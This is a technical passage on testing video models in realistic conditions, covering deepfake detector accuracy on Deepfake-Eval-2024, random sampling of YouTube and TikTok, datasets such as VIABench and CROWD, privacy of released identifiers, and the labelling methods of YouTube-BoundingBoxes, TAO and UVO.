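The team excluded every video labelled "unknown". Its leader rechecked 243 videos and disagreed with the original label on 6.6% of them. For 2.1% of the 243 videos, one person had chosen "real" and the other "fake". The remaining disagreements involved "unknown".

Chandra and colleagues conclude from this that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. That doesn't follow, even if the labels are right, because the labellers could search for the original video or read a fact-check, whereas the detectors were given only the file. Some fakes may leave no detectable trace in the file.

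### How far the scores fell

Chandra and colleagues tested three freely available video detectors without further training. They then fine-tuned each one on 60% of the dataset and tested it on the other 40%.

| Detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 75% |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 65% |
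| StyleFlow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 53% |

FTCN and StyleFlow were no better than guessing before fine-tuning. The abstract reports an average fall in AUC of 50% for video, but the table in the current version shows falls of 34%, 43% and 46%, an average of 41%. Even if all three detectors had dropped to 0.5, the average fall would have been only 46%. The text also reports an average gain of 57.6% from fine-tuning, but the table shows 27%. The 50% and 57.6% figures may be left over from an earlier set of results.

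The fall reflects several differences between the old and new test data, including newer generation tools, more varied scenes and repeated compression. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) provides some evidence about the tools. Its dataset contains more than 500,000 fake images, which were made with modern generation methods rather than collected from social media. Fewer than half of the detectors tested had an AUC above 0.60, so new tools can defeat a detector even when the fakes have not circulated on social networks. JPEG compression lowered some scores further. Testers can also study this effect by simulating a platform's compression on clean clips.

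The test also included six commercial video detectors, under anonymous names. The best reached 78% accuracy and an AUC of 0.79, and the next two reached 66% and 59% accuracy. The fine-tuned GenConViT nearly matched the best one's accuracy and had a slightly higher AUC, though on a smaller set of videos. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the commercial detectors' advantage may come mainly from better training data.

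The fine-tuned scores may underestimate what these designs can do. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retrained one of the image detectors with better settings and raised its accuracy on the dataset's images from 63% to 81%, close to the best commercial image detector's 82%. Nobody has shown that the video detectors would improve as much, but the result suggests that a low score may not be due to the design alone.

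The fine-tuned scores might also be higher than the detectors would get on new video. The training and test parts come from the same sources and the same year, so a detector could learn features specific to that collection. For example, the most common resolution is 1,280 × 720 for the real videos and 576 × 720 for the fakes, and a detector might pick up traces of that difference. The paper is also unclear about whether near-copies, such as two crops of the same video, stayed in the dataset. If they did, versions of one video could be in both the training and test parts.

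### Which videos the detectors got wrong

Chandra and colleagues searched the test videos by hand for features associated with lower accuracy. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each kind of fake and the other videos, apparently in percentage points.

| Kind of fake | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently generated by a diffusion model | 21.3 | 5.4 |
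| Real and fake faces in the same video | 31 | 16.9 |
| Edits to something other than a face | 17.4 | 35.5 |

A diffusion model, such as OpenAI's Sora, generates a video by removing random noise step by step. The researchers identified these videos from watermarks and visual signs. They attribute most of the original gap to the detectors' unfamiliarity, because the gap shrank after the detectors trained on similar videos.

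The comparison exaggerates the gap, however, because every video in these three groups is fake, while the videos they are compared with include all the real ones, which the detectors recognised better than fakes. The figures for diffusion videos before fine-tuning are averages for GenConViT and FTCN. GenConViT got 60% of all videos right but only 50% of the fakes, and FTCN got 51% and 34%. (The published recall for FTCN is 0.67, but the published miss rate of 0.66 implies a recall of 0.34, the only value that fits the accuracy and F1.) Average accuracy was therefore 13 or 14 points lower on fakes than on the whole dataset. Comparing diffusion videos with other fakes would show how much of the 21.3 points comes from diffusion.

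After fine-tuning, the detectors scored about 7 points lower on an average fake than on the whole dataset, by the same calculation. The remaining gap for diffusion videos was smaller, at 5.4 points, so the detectors may no longer have found them harder than other fakes.

Edits outside the face remained a problem after fine-tuning. A detector that analyses only cropped faces can't detect a fake object in the background, however many examples it trains on. The gap may have doubled simply because fine-tuning raised accuracy on the other videos. Scenes that mix real and fake faces are difficult because many detectors assume that a fake video is fake throughout.

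These features account for only some of the errors. The detectors also failed on videos in which people could find nothing unusual.

### What the selection leaves out

People used TrueMedia.org mostly when they couldn't tell whether something was real, so obvious fakes and obviously genuine videos are rarer in the dataset than on social networks. This probably lowers the detectors' scores, although videos that are hard for people to judge aren't necessarily hard for detectors. The dataset also leaves out fakes so convincing that nobody thought to check them.

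Dropping the "unknown" videos probably raises the scores. Under the labelling rules, a video is "unknown" if its quality is too poor to judge the mouth movements and no source establishes whether it is fake. The label also covers filters, visual effects and face swaps made before 2023, which might not involve AI. Blurry, heavily compressed and filtered clips are common in casual video, and a detector in use would have to give some answer for them.

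The face filter narrows the dataset further. It would remove a fake video of an explosion with nobody in view, although such a video could easily mislead people.

Detectors also fail to produce a score for some files, for instance because the video is too long or the software finds a face in too few frames. Chandra and colleagues left those files out when they calculated each detector's results. Suppose a detector processes 800 of 1,000 videos and is right about 640 of them. Its reported accuracy is 80%, but someone who submits all 1,000 gets a correct answer for only 64%. Detectors may also have skipped different files, so one that skips the difficult files can score higher than one that attempts them all. Publishing the share of skipped files beside each score would let readers calculate accuracy over all the files.

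It is unclear whether these choices make the published scores too low or too high overall, and the answer also depends on how a detector is used. The dataset's mixture of videos is fairly realistic for a service that checks videos that worry journalists, but very different from what a platform scanning every upload would process.

### If one upload in a hundred is fake

Fakes make up 47% of the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. A platform that scans everything would probably find a far smaller share, and a detector's precision depends heavily on that share, as it did for the rare car crashes in an earlier example. If π is the share of fakes, r the recall and f the false-positive rate (the share of real videos that the detector wrongly flags), then:

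precision = πr/(πr + (1 − π)f)

The next table applies this to 10,000 uploads, 100 of them fake. GenConViT's recall and false-positive rate come from the paper's supplement. The best commercial detector has no published false-positive rate, but its precision, its recall and the numbers of real and fake videos imply a rate of about 21%.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Fakes flagged | Real videos flagged | Precision |
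|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT, original | 50% | 31% | 50 | 3,069 | 1.6% |
| GenConViT, fine-tuned | 65% | 17% | 65 | 1,683 | 3.7% |
| Best commercial | 77% | about 21% | 77 | about 2,050 | 3.6% |

Picking videos at random would give a precision of 1%, and even the better detectors are less than four times as precise. The fine-tuned GenConViT would flag about 26 real videos for every fake it flagged. Its precision on the dataset itself was 78%, which is the relevant figure for a service where about half the submissions are fake.

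The calculation assumes that the detectors make errors at the same rate on ordinary uploads as on suspicious ones. Ordinary real videos are probably easier to classify, so the false-positive rate may be lower. If it were ten times lower for the fine-tuned GenConViT, at 1.7%, precision would rise to about 28%. For half of the videos it flags to be fake, it could wrongly flag only about one real video in 150. Testing whether any detector comes close to that would require a large random sample of genuine uploads, which Deepfake-Eval-2024 doesn't provide.

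### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Independent tests of newer detectors on circulated video are still small. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) used 173 videos and 232 images from social media. Many of the detectors it tested work on single images, so the researchers gave them ten frames from each video and chose a rule that can catch a video even if only one frame is manipulated. This rule suits partly faked videos but creates more false alarms because, as with worst-neighbour accuracy, an error on one frame is enough to get the whole video wrong.

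*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) tests three video detectors on 50 real and 50 fake videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024. According to the paper, the sample is too small to show trends across generators or types of content. With a sample this size, an AUC of 0.70 could easily be off by 0.10 in either direction. The test also averaged eight frames taken 30 frames apart, which cover about seven seconds at the usual frame rate. Videos in the full dataset last 80 seconds on average, so this method could miss a fake scene.

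The most detailed recent figures come from *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), in which Miyachi and Uys test a detector made by their company, BitMind. The company builds the detector from the winning entries in an ongoing competition, which rewards some participants for generating media that fool detectors and others for submitting better detectors. It also keeps adding new fakes to the training data.

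The April 2026 version of BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.822 (95% confidence interval 0.791 to 0.848) on 814 videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024. This is slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial detector in the original study and equal to the fine-tuned GenConViT. Miyachi and Uys call the lead over the commercial detector marginal at most. The comparison is also only approximate, because the commercial detector was scored on the full dataset. BitMind trains on material it continuously collects from the web, which might include some of the test videos. The company checked several other datasets for such overlap but doesn't list Deepfake-Eval-2024 as one of those it checked.

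At its normal threshold, the BitMind detector caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the real videos. If one in a hundred uploads were fake, about 4% of the videos it flagged would be fake. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of real videos would raise that share to about 19% but catch only 24% of the fakes. The figures for the stricter threshold are uncertain because the test included 429 real videos, and 1% of those is about four. Miyachi and Uys also cite an independent audit of public detection tools, including theirs, that found low recall.

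Laboratory scores remain much higher. BitMind's specialised model for videos of people had an AUC of 0.9985 on a checked sample from Celeb-DF v2. A different model was tested on Deepfake-Eval-2024, so the two scores don't exactly measure the gap between laboratory and online video.

Because a 2026 detector's score on fakes from 2024 doesn't measure its accuracy on current ones, Miyachi and Uys also tested the April version on 17,039 videos that competitors generated in late June and early July 2026. It caught 80% of them, a higher share than on Deepfake-Eval-2024. These videos came directly from the competition, so they hadn't been edited and reposted, as videos on social networks often are. The set contains no real videos, so it can't be used to measure false alarms on current footage.

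## Sampling ordinary recordings to match the conditions of use

Running a deepfake detector on a random sample of a platform's ordinary uploads would show how many false alarms it raises across the whole platform. Testers can estimate any other model's accuracy in everyday use the same way, by randomly sampling clips from everyday footage.

### Groups and weights

The tester first defines the population, which is every clip the score should apply to. The definition needs to be specific, such as "every clip recorded by one company's doorbells in Britain this year" rather than "doorbell videos". The tester then chooses a sampling frame, a list or stream that contains the population and allows random draws. The company's log of clips could serve as the frame. If the company deletes clips quickly, its software can instead save each new clip for testing with a fixed probability, say 1 in 10,000.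 Clips outside the frame can't enter the test set, so if customers delete embarrassing clips before the draw, the score doesn't cover them.

A plain random draw of 1,000 clips would already give a fair estimate of overall accuracy. But if a tenth of the clips come from the night, the sample has only about 100 night clips, and an accuracy of 70% on those could easily be off by 9 points either way. Testers therefore divide the population into groups in which they expect different accuracy, and sample each group separately. They might label 500 day clips and 500 night clips. Since night clips are now far too common in the test set, each group's accuracy has to count in proportion to the group's share of real use:

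estimated accuracy = Σ W(g) · A(g)

The estimated accuracy in use is the sum of W(g) × A(g) over all groups, where W(g) is the share of clips in use that belong to group g and A(g) is the model's accuracy on the sample from that group. Suppose a model is right on 95% of day clips and 70% of night clips. Its accuracy on a test set split evenly between the two is 82.5%. If 10% of the clips in use are night clips, the estimate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70, or 92.5%. For a user with 40% night clips, it is 85%.

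The formula has the same form as the one Yi and colleagues wrote for kinds of damage, but the night clips here are a random sample of the night clips encountered in use, rather than clean clips darkened in software or dark clips found by searching.

The weights are much easier to measure than the accuracies because nobody has to label what the clips show. For day and night, the camera's clock is nearly enough. If the share of night clips changes in winter, the tester can update the weights without labelling anything, as long as the winter night clips resemble the ones already tested. An error in the weights affects the estimate in proportion to the difference in accuracy between the groups. If accuracy is 25 points lower at night, overestimating the share of night clips by 10 percentage points lowers the estimate by 2.5 points.

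Sampling extra night clips makes the estimate of overall accuracy slightly less precise. If 10% of use is at night, an even split between day and night clips gives an overall margin of error of about 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of the same size. But the even split also reduces the margin for night accuracy from 9 points to 4, which makes it a good choice for anyone concerned about performance at night.

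These margins assume that the clips are independent, but clips from the same camera are not. If each camera contributes m clips and errors on clips from the same camera have correlation ρ, a sample of n clips gives the same precision as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent clips. With 20 clips from each of 50 cameras and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 clips are equivalent to 1,000/2.9, or about 345, independent clips. Adding clips from new cameras therefore improves precision more than adding clips from the same ones.

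### Uploads or views

For posted video, the tester has to decide whether to sample from uploads or from viewings. *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube* (2016) compared 1,814 videos that 158 people had watched with 1,125 random ones. The watched videos tended to be more popular, which is not surprising because most uploads get little attention. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) used random samples of the platform and found that a video with only 150 views ranks above about two thirds of YouTube videos.

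Suppose that popular videos make up 10% of uploads and 95% of views, and that a model is right on 90% of popular videos and 60% of the others. It will be right on 63% of uploads but 88.5% of views. The first figure matters for a platform that scans every upload, and the second for an app that describes videos to people while they watch.

Either kind of random sample can still contain too few examples of rare events. *A First Look at Scams on YouTube* (2021) used search instead, because any random sample small enough for people to watch would contain virtually no scams.

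### Why search results are not a random sample

Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran identical searches through YouTube's official API every five days for twelve weeks. The six topics included Brexit and the 2014 football World Cup. Each search covered four weeks in the past, so the results should hardly have changed, but in the worst cases the first and last lists shared only about 46% of their videos. Deleted videos can't explain this, because later searches also returned old videos that earlier ones had missed. When researchers repeated a search within minutes for *Watching Popular Musicians Learn by Ear* (2024), dozens of videos were missing from the new results.

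In Efstratiou's test, searches returned shorter videos and videos with more likes more consistently, although the features he measured explained little of the variation. If YouTube published each video's chance of being drawn, a tester could correct for this bias by giving a video with twice the chance half the weight. Without those chances, a tester can't weight search results to match a random sample.

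Recommendations have a similar bias. Platforms want to keep people watching, as Zheng and colleagues point out, and so have reason to recommend videos that already hold viewers' attention. Someone who collects test clips by following recommendations from one video to the next will get too many popular ones.

### How researchers sample YouTube at random

Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier, so researchers can sample the platform by guessing identifiers at random. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) published the first large sample of this kind in *Dialing for Videos*. Random guesses rarely succeed because there are about 18 quintillion possible identifiers. If YouTube had a billion videos, about one guess in 18.4 billion would find one, according to *How big is YouTube?*, an account of the project by one of its members.

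The team made the guessing practical by using YouTube's search engine, which ignores capitalization, so one search covers many identifiers. Shortcuts like this made the method about 32,000 times as efficient, and the team collected more than 10,000 videos over several months.

An older method, random prefix sampling, is faster still. When an identifier contains a hyphen, the search engine also indexes the part before the hyphen, so a search for a few random characters returns videos whose identifiers begin with those characters followed by a hyphen. *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018) used random five-character strings to retrieve 515,999 videos. Zheng and colleagues found the method's results sufficiently similar to those of full guessing, although some researchers had doubted that it was truly random. Zheng's group now uses it for its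 own samples, which take a few hours to collect.

TikTok is harder to sample. The first half of a TikTok video's identifier encodes the second when it was posted, so Zheng and colleagues pick a random second and try tens of thousands of possible endings. Collecting a sample this way takes months. TikTok offers approved researchers a "random" option, but an audit that Zheng and colleagues cite found that more than 55% of the videos it returned had been posted on a Saturday.

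These methods may stop working whenever a platform changes its software. YouTube increasingly blocks automated queries, probably in part because companies download so much video to train AI models. Another approach is to sample from an existing list of channels. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) drew 1.4 million channels at random from the records of Social Blade, a statistics site that has indexed more than 68 million. That list probably favours popular channels, which suited a study of accounts with large audiences but would make it a poor source of family videos for testing a model.

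A random sample of YouTube still doesn't match the conditions of use for most systems. It includes music videos, for example, which a doorbell camera's model will never have to process. The sample is mainly useful for checking how typical a test set is of the platform. If the videos in a test set mostly have between 1,000 and 10,000 views, they are in the top tenth of YouTube by view count, according to Zheng and colleagues' figures. View counts, lengths and languages don't show whether the pictures are dark or shaky, however, so people would also have to watch some of the sample.

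### Video filmed by blind people

Blind people film very differently from the people whose videos fill most datasets, because they can't check whether the lens is covered, the picture is upside down or the object of interest is in view. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 761 videos to test how well video-language models could assist blind users. Visually impaired creators filmed 530 of the videos, about 44 hours in all, and posted them on YouTube, Bilibili or Douyin. The researchers found these by keyword search and screened them by hand. Sighted annotators filmed the other 231 while acting as a blind person, because the researchers found very little posted video of the third task below.

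In the first task, the model has to give reminders, warning the user about a step, an obstacle or a blocked camera at the right moment without being asked. In the second, it answers a question about the scene using only what the camera has recorded so far. In the third, it guides the user over several turns, for instance to help them read the display on a washing machine. GPT-5 scored each output by its similarity to a written reference answer. The table shows five of the sixteen models, with scores out of 100.

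| Model | Reminders | Questions | Guidance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 25.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.8 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 13.6 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5's lead over Gemini is uncertain because GPT-5 judged its own answers. The reminder scores of the proprietary and open models aren't strictly comparable, because the proprietary models received one frame at a time while the open ones could also use earlier frames.

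The overall column depends on an unstated choice of weights. GPT-5's overall score of 28.8 is only possible if reminders make up about four fifths of the total. That may be right for someone who wants help walking through a city. But if someone uses the assistant mostly at home, and 20% of the help they need is reminders, 70% answers and 10% guidance, GPT-5's score for them is 53.6. Different weights can also change the order of models, since Qwen is ahead of InternVL on guidance and behind it on the other tasks. Choosing the right weights would require recording how often blind people need each kind of help.

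For reminders, a model has to produce the right content within the right few seconds. InternVL3.5-8B flagged 43% of the events in time. When the researchers gave it the right moment, its reminders scored about 44 out of 100. Multiplying the two gives 19, close to its score of 18.5, so errors in timing and content each reduced its score by more than half.

The published formulas have no penalty for unnecessary warnings, so a model that gave every correct warning along with hundreds of needless ones could get a perfect score, though few people would want to use it while walking down a street. LiveCC, a model that comments on video as it arrives, caught 76% of the events by talking almost constantly, but it scored only 3.1 because most of its comments were irrelevant.

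Processing time is missing as well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond to 32 frames on the researchers' hardware. Under the annotation rules, most warnings should come when the obstacle is 1.5 to 2 metres ahead. A user walking slowly, at one metre per second, would hit it before the model finished responding.

Even so, the posted videos test whether a model can tell a user when to move the camera, which a sighted person's travel video would not. In one clip, a user asks how much time is left on a washing machine, but the display is too far away to read. The reference answer is to move the camera closer. GPT-5 gave that answer, Gemini gave a wrong number, and two open models replied that the control panel shows the time.

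The sample is still far from random. It leaves out blind people who film only for themselves, as well as published videos whose titles didn't match the researchers' keywords or whose clips fell below a quality standard. The role-played videos use sighted actors, who know where the washing machine is, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the test may not carry over to blind users.

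ORBIT, an earlier dataset from 2021, avoids some of these problems because its makers recruited the people who filmed. Using their phones, 77 blind and low-vision people recorded 486 of their own belongings. A model learns each person's things from a few videos and then has to recognise them in new ones, including cluttered scenes. Since the dataset keeps each person's videos together, a tester can score every user separately and see whether the model hardly works for some of them despite a good average. But the task is narrower, and the videos may be more careful than what participants would record in a hurry, because they knew they were filming to teach a model and followed instructions.

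### Routine driving from dashcams

People tend to post dashcam video of collisions, near misses and arguments. In *CROWD*, Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) collected ordinary driving instead. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "driving video in" followed by a city's name, and for long videos that people play in the background to relax. They kept continuous, unedited stretches of urban driving and removed crashes, police stops, protests, motorways and country roads. This left 107,407 segments, totalling 36,204 hours, from 238 countries and territories.

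This reverses WildDash's hazard-based selection, but leaving out everything unusual doesn't make a sample representative. Alam and colleagues call theirs a "non-probability convenience sample", because nobody knows the chance that a given road or trip would be included. The United States supplies 29% of the hours, and the top 1% of places supply 69%. Just over half of the places have a single segment. Only 11% of the uploads were filmed entirely at night.

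The dataset comes with two sets of weights, one that gives every town the same total weight and one that does the same for every country. Both stop New York from dominating a result, but the country weights make a small island nation count as much as India. Either set could easily mislead someone who wants to know how accurate a model will be in use. A delivery company in Hanoi, for example, would have to calculate its own weights from its routes and hours.

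Excluding crashes hardly affects an estimate of average accuracy. If one clip in 10,000 shows a crash or near miss, leaving those clips out can't change the average by more than about 0.01 percentage points. But the dataset then can't be used to measure performance in the moments that matter most for safety.

Its object labels set a tighter limit because they are pseudo-labels, which the detector YOLO11x produced and nobody corrected. Scoring another detector against them measures how closely it agrees with YOLO11x. Alam and colleagues checked 480 frames by hand, using only boxes with at least 70% confidence. They judged all 1,296 boxes correct, though reviewers may accept boxes too readily when shown them. The detector had missed another 423 objects. It found 83% of the cars, 60% of the trucks and 31% of the traffic lights. If a perfect detector were scored against these labels, 69% of its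 traffic light detections would count as false alarms.

For the hand check, the researchers took 40 day frames and 40 night frames from each of six continents and pooled them to get an overall recall of 75%. This figure doesn't estimate recall for the whole dataset, because night frames are half of the sample but a small part of the dataset, and Africa counts as much as North America, which has eleven times as many hours of video. Weighting each of the twelve groups by its hours would give an estimate for the whole dataset.

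CROWD is more useful as a source to sample from than as a finished test set. A tester could pick segments at random within groups, have people label a few hundred frames, and compare a model's accuracy between countries or between day and night. The long segments also suit tests of whether a tracker keeps following an object, although some still contain cuts. Software flagged 52,838 possible cuts, and the team had reviewed 7,347 of them and found that a third were real. The dataset includes a split that puts each YouTube channel in either the training data or the test data, but not both. Videos from one channel often share a camera and a route, so splitting segments at random would let a model train on nearly the same footage it is tested on.

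### Footage found online and footage made to order

Researchers can also pay or recruit people to film. For Ego4D, more than 900 people in nine countries wore cameras during everyday activities and recorded over 3,000 hours. For the Perception Test, about 100 participants filmed roughly 11,600 short videos, mostly following scripts designed to test skills such as memory and understanding of physics.

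The clearest advantage of recruiting people to record footage is consent. Participants can learn what the footage is for before they record it, whereas most people who post a video online don't expect it to become test data. Researchers can also ask participants about their age, sex or disability, then check whether a model works worse for some groups. With online video, researchers usually have to guess these traits, as Pu and colleagues did for race.

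Realism is less clear-cut. A script guarantees that an event happens on camera, but the recording can't show how often it happens in real life. People who wear a camera all day may forget about it, or avoid doing things they would rather not share. Posted video is distorted too, because the uploader chose only the best or strangest part.

Online collections usually cover more places than recruited filming does. CROWD, for example, has footage from 10,538 towns and cities, more than any recruiter could afford to visit. But recruiters can commission footage that is missing, whereas a search only returns what people have already posted. If a test set has too few night clips from villages, a recruiter can hire villagers to film at night.

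Studies that put cameras in volunteers' cars combine some of these strengths. The cameras record uneventful trips too, so the footage is a nearly complete record of the volunteers' driving. Alam and colleagues list an American study with about 47,000 hours of driving data and a European one with more than 88,000. Volunteers may drive differently from other people, but a tester can sample their trips at random and know each trip's chance of being chosen. Such studies are expensive, and privacy rules often prevent other researchers from using the video.

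### Privacy and the release of identifiers

Better sampling can make the privacy problem worse. Popular creators want an audience, but many of the videos in a random sample seem meant for a few friends or relatives, as Zheng and colleagues noticed in their samples. Zuckerman and McGrady value random sampling because it reaches this everyday video. The people in these videos, including passers-by, did not expect researchers to watch them.

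Many datasets of online video therefore leave out the video files. Alam and colleagues release YouTube identifiers, start and end times, and the pseudo-labels, and each user downloads the footage from YouTube. This avoids distributing copies of other people's work. It also leaves uploaders some control, since new users of the dataset can no longer download a video that its uploader has deleted or made private, although copies already downloaded are not affected. YouTube had already returned no information for 2,762 of the 82,484 uploads when the team requested it, so later users will test on a slightly different set.

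An identifier is not anonymous, though, because it leads straight to the video, with its faces, number plates and front doors. The CROWD release also includes the uploaders' titles and descriptions, some of which may contain names or contact details. Alam and colleagues ask users not to identify or track anyone, but anyone who downloads the public files could still do so.

Zheng and colleagues treat even the identifiers as sensitive. They planned two versions of their YouTube and TikTok samples for 2026. The public version has no identifiers, titles or channel names, and researchers must apply and agree to privacy rules to get the full version. The public version is enough to compare view counts or lengths, but not to run a vision model.

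A company testing its own cameras can avoid part of this trade-off. The weights in the formula are only counts, so each camera can report how many day and night clips it recorded without sending any of them. The company needs footage only to measure accuracy within each group, which it can get from customers who agree to share clips. The remaining risk is that these customers have tidier homes or better-lit streets than those who refuse.

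## Getting reliable labels for unlabelled video

Testers can't score a model on video clips until someone labels what the clips show. A short video can need thousands of labels, while a photograph may need only one. Large video datasets are therefore usually only partly labelled, and the choice of what to leave unlabelled affects the scores.

### Why video takes so long to label

The number of frames is the most obvious problem. In *Unidentified Video Objects* (Wang, Feiszli and colleagues, 2021), trained people took 16.3 minutes on average to outline every object in a frame, or 45 minutes if they also had to link each object to its outlines in other frames. At 45 minutes per frame, labelling a three-second clip with 30 frames per second would take more than 67 hours.

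Objects also leave the picture and come back. If a white van disappears behind a lorry and a white van comes out, the labeller has to decide whether it is the same one. Actions are similarly hard to label because many have no exact start or end. If one labeller starts a high jump at the run-up and marks seconds 2 to 6, while another starts at take-off and marks seconds 4 to 6, the intervals share two seconds out of four, an intersection over union of 0.5. A model that agreed perfectly with one labeller would fail a test that required more than 50% overlap with the other.

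Many things people film don't fit a list of classes drawn up in advance. COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has 80 object classes. In the YouTube clips that Wang and colleagues labelled, 57% of the objects belonged to none of them. These included ski poles, pliers, dog leashes, and objects that labellers could see but not identify.

### How Google labelled YouTube-BoundingBoxes

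Much of the research on neighbouring frames uses frames from *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* (Real, Shlens and colleagues, 2017). For this dataset, a team at Google drew 5.6 million boxes on frames from about 240,000 videos, using 23 of the COCO classes.

The team started with a sample of public YouTube videos. Software discarded videos that changed little between frames, such as slide shows, and those with unusually short scenes, a sign of heavy editing. The team also kept only videos with fewer than 100 views, which removed many professional productions and reduced the bias of search results towards good lighting and steady cameras. They cut the remaining videos into clips of about 19 seconds.

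This produced enough clips of people, but not of rarer things such as zebras. For the other classes, the team ran image classifiers on one frame per second and kept the million most promising videos. They set the classifiers' thresholds low to avoid collecting only easy examples. Even so, labellers probably never saw objects that the classifiers missed completely.

People then labelled the clips in four stages. In the first, one person looked at five evenly spaced frames and decided whether a given class, such as "boat", appeared in any of them. If it didn't, the team dropped the clip. In the second, three people went through the clip at one frame per second and voted on whether the class was present in each frame. In the third, one person drew a box around a single object of that class in every frame or marked it as absent. In the fourth, other people checked the result, with one checker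 for the training and validation data and three for the test data, and the team discarded any box they rejected.

Crowd workers did the first two stages, and some didn't read questions to the end, even ones only a few lines long. The team therefore split difficult questions into short ones for different workers. For aeroplanes, one worker decided whether the outside of an aeroplane was visible, another whether the camera was outside the plane, and a third whether the plane was real or a toy, cartoon or video game. Trained staff drew and checked the boxes.

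The box rules allowed labellers to use other frames to identify an object. A vague shape could count as a train if an earlier frame showed the train clearly. This is reasonable for testing a model that processes the whole video, but it can be unfair to an image classifier that receives only the unclear frame.

### What one class per frame leaves out

Checkers accepted at least 98% of the boxes in every class of Google's YouTube-BoundingBoxes dataset. That figure measures the accuracy of the existing boxes and doesn't account for missing ones. The dataset's page describes the labels as "single-object" boxes. A clip labelled for "dog" has boxes for one dog, and usually none for a second dog or the dog's owner.

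Missing boxes can make a detector look worse than it is. Real and colleagues trained a detector on COCO and tested it on both COCO and YouTube-BoundingBoxes. Its mAP over all 23 classes was 0.43 on COCO and 0.37 on YouTube-BoundingBoxes, but for people alone the score fell from 0.41 to 0.12. People often appear in clips labelled for another class, and each correct detection of an unlabelled person counts as a false alarm. When the researchers used only frames with a labelled person, precision improved but remained below the COCO level, possibly because those frames still contained other unlabelled people. Missing labels can't explain the whole drop, however, because the detector also missed many of the people who did have boxes.

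Gu and colleagues used the single listed class as the correct answer when they trained and tested their image classifiers. When Shankar and colleagues reviewed a sample of the same anchor frames, they added missing labels to 41% of those they kept, an average of half a label per anchor. Before the review, their best network gave the listed class for 88.1% of the anchors, so at most 11.9% of its answers can have been marked wrong because of missing labels. The network had trained on frames from the same collection, which may have taught it to name the object that labellers would have boxed.

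The dataset also has few frames that contain none of the 23 classes. Labellers had to rule out every class separately to confirm such a frame, so the team collected only about 26,000 of them, compared with more than nine million frames that contain a listed class. This leaves little data for testing how often a model detects a listed object in a frame that has none.

### Three ways to spend a labelling budget

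A labelling team can save work by labelling fewer frames or objects, or by recording less about each object. The table compares YouTube-BoundingBoxes with two later datasets, UVO and TAO. UVO comes from *Unidentified Video Objects*. *TAO* (Dave, Khurana and colleagues, 2020) provides labelled videos for testing trackers, which are models that follow objects from frame to frame.

| Dataset | What people labelled | Object classes | Labelled frames per second |
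|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-BoundingBoxes | One object of one class per labelled clip | 23 | 1 |
| TAO | Up to ten moving objects per video | 833 | 1 |
| UVO, test set | Every object | None | 30 |

One way to reduce the work is to label one frame per second, which is a thirtieth of the frames in an ordinary video. The labels can miss a ball that crosses the picture in half a second, and scores based on them leave out errors between labelled frames. Dave and colleagues chose one frame per second partly because an earlier tracking study had found that labelling every frame didn't change how models compared.

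Wang and colleagues got a different result when they trained one model on 30 labelled frames per second and another on six. They scored both by average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over several overlap thresholds. With test labels at 30 frames per second, the first model scored 17.2 and the second 14.5. With test labels at six, they scored 14.1 and 14.8, so the first model's advantage disappeared. Part of that advantage may have come from training and testing at the same frame rate, but it would still matter to someone running a model at 30 frames per second, and the sparser test would have hidden it.

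Sparse labels are less of a problem for training. A model trained on twice as many videos, with labels at one frame per second and software filling in labels for the other frames, scored 16.0 on the densely labelled test.

Checking almost 3,000 videos for each of 833 classes is impractical, so TAO's labellers checked each class in only some videos. Some labellers first marked objects that moved and tracked them with boxes, without using a list of classes. Others then named each object, using an existing list of more than 1,200 classes where possible and their own terms otherwise. Finally, for each class named in a video, labellers recorded whether they had labelled every object of that class, and they confirmed that a sample of other classes was absent.

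This approach is known as federated labelling, because the dataset works like many small ones, each fully checked for only some classes. The scoring has to ignore any detection that the labels can't confirm or rule out:

| Status of a class in a video | Tracker misses a labelled object | Tracker reports an object with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Every object of the class has a label | Counts as a miss | Counts as a false alarm |
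| Only some objects have a label | Counts as a miss | Ignored |
| Labellers confirmed that the class is absent | Cannot happen | Counts as a false alarm |
| Nobody checked | Cannot happen | Ignored |

In one TAO video, labellers marked every person but only some of the camels, and confirmed that there were no bicycles. Reporting an extra camel does not lower a tracker's precision, since the camel may be real, but reporting a bicycle does.

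Under this rule, a tracker can report any number of false camel detections without penalty in videos that nobody checked for camels. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that this can overestimate performance on one of their scores. Scores for single classes can also be noisy, so an overall average is safer to rely on than the score for camels alone.

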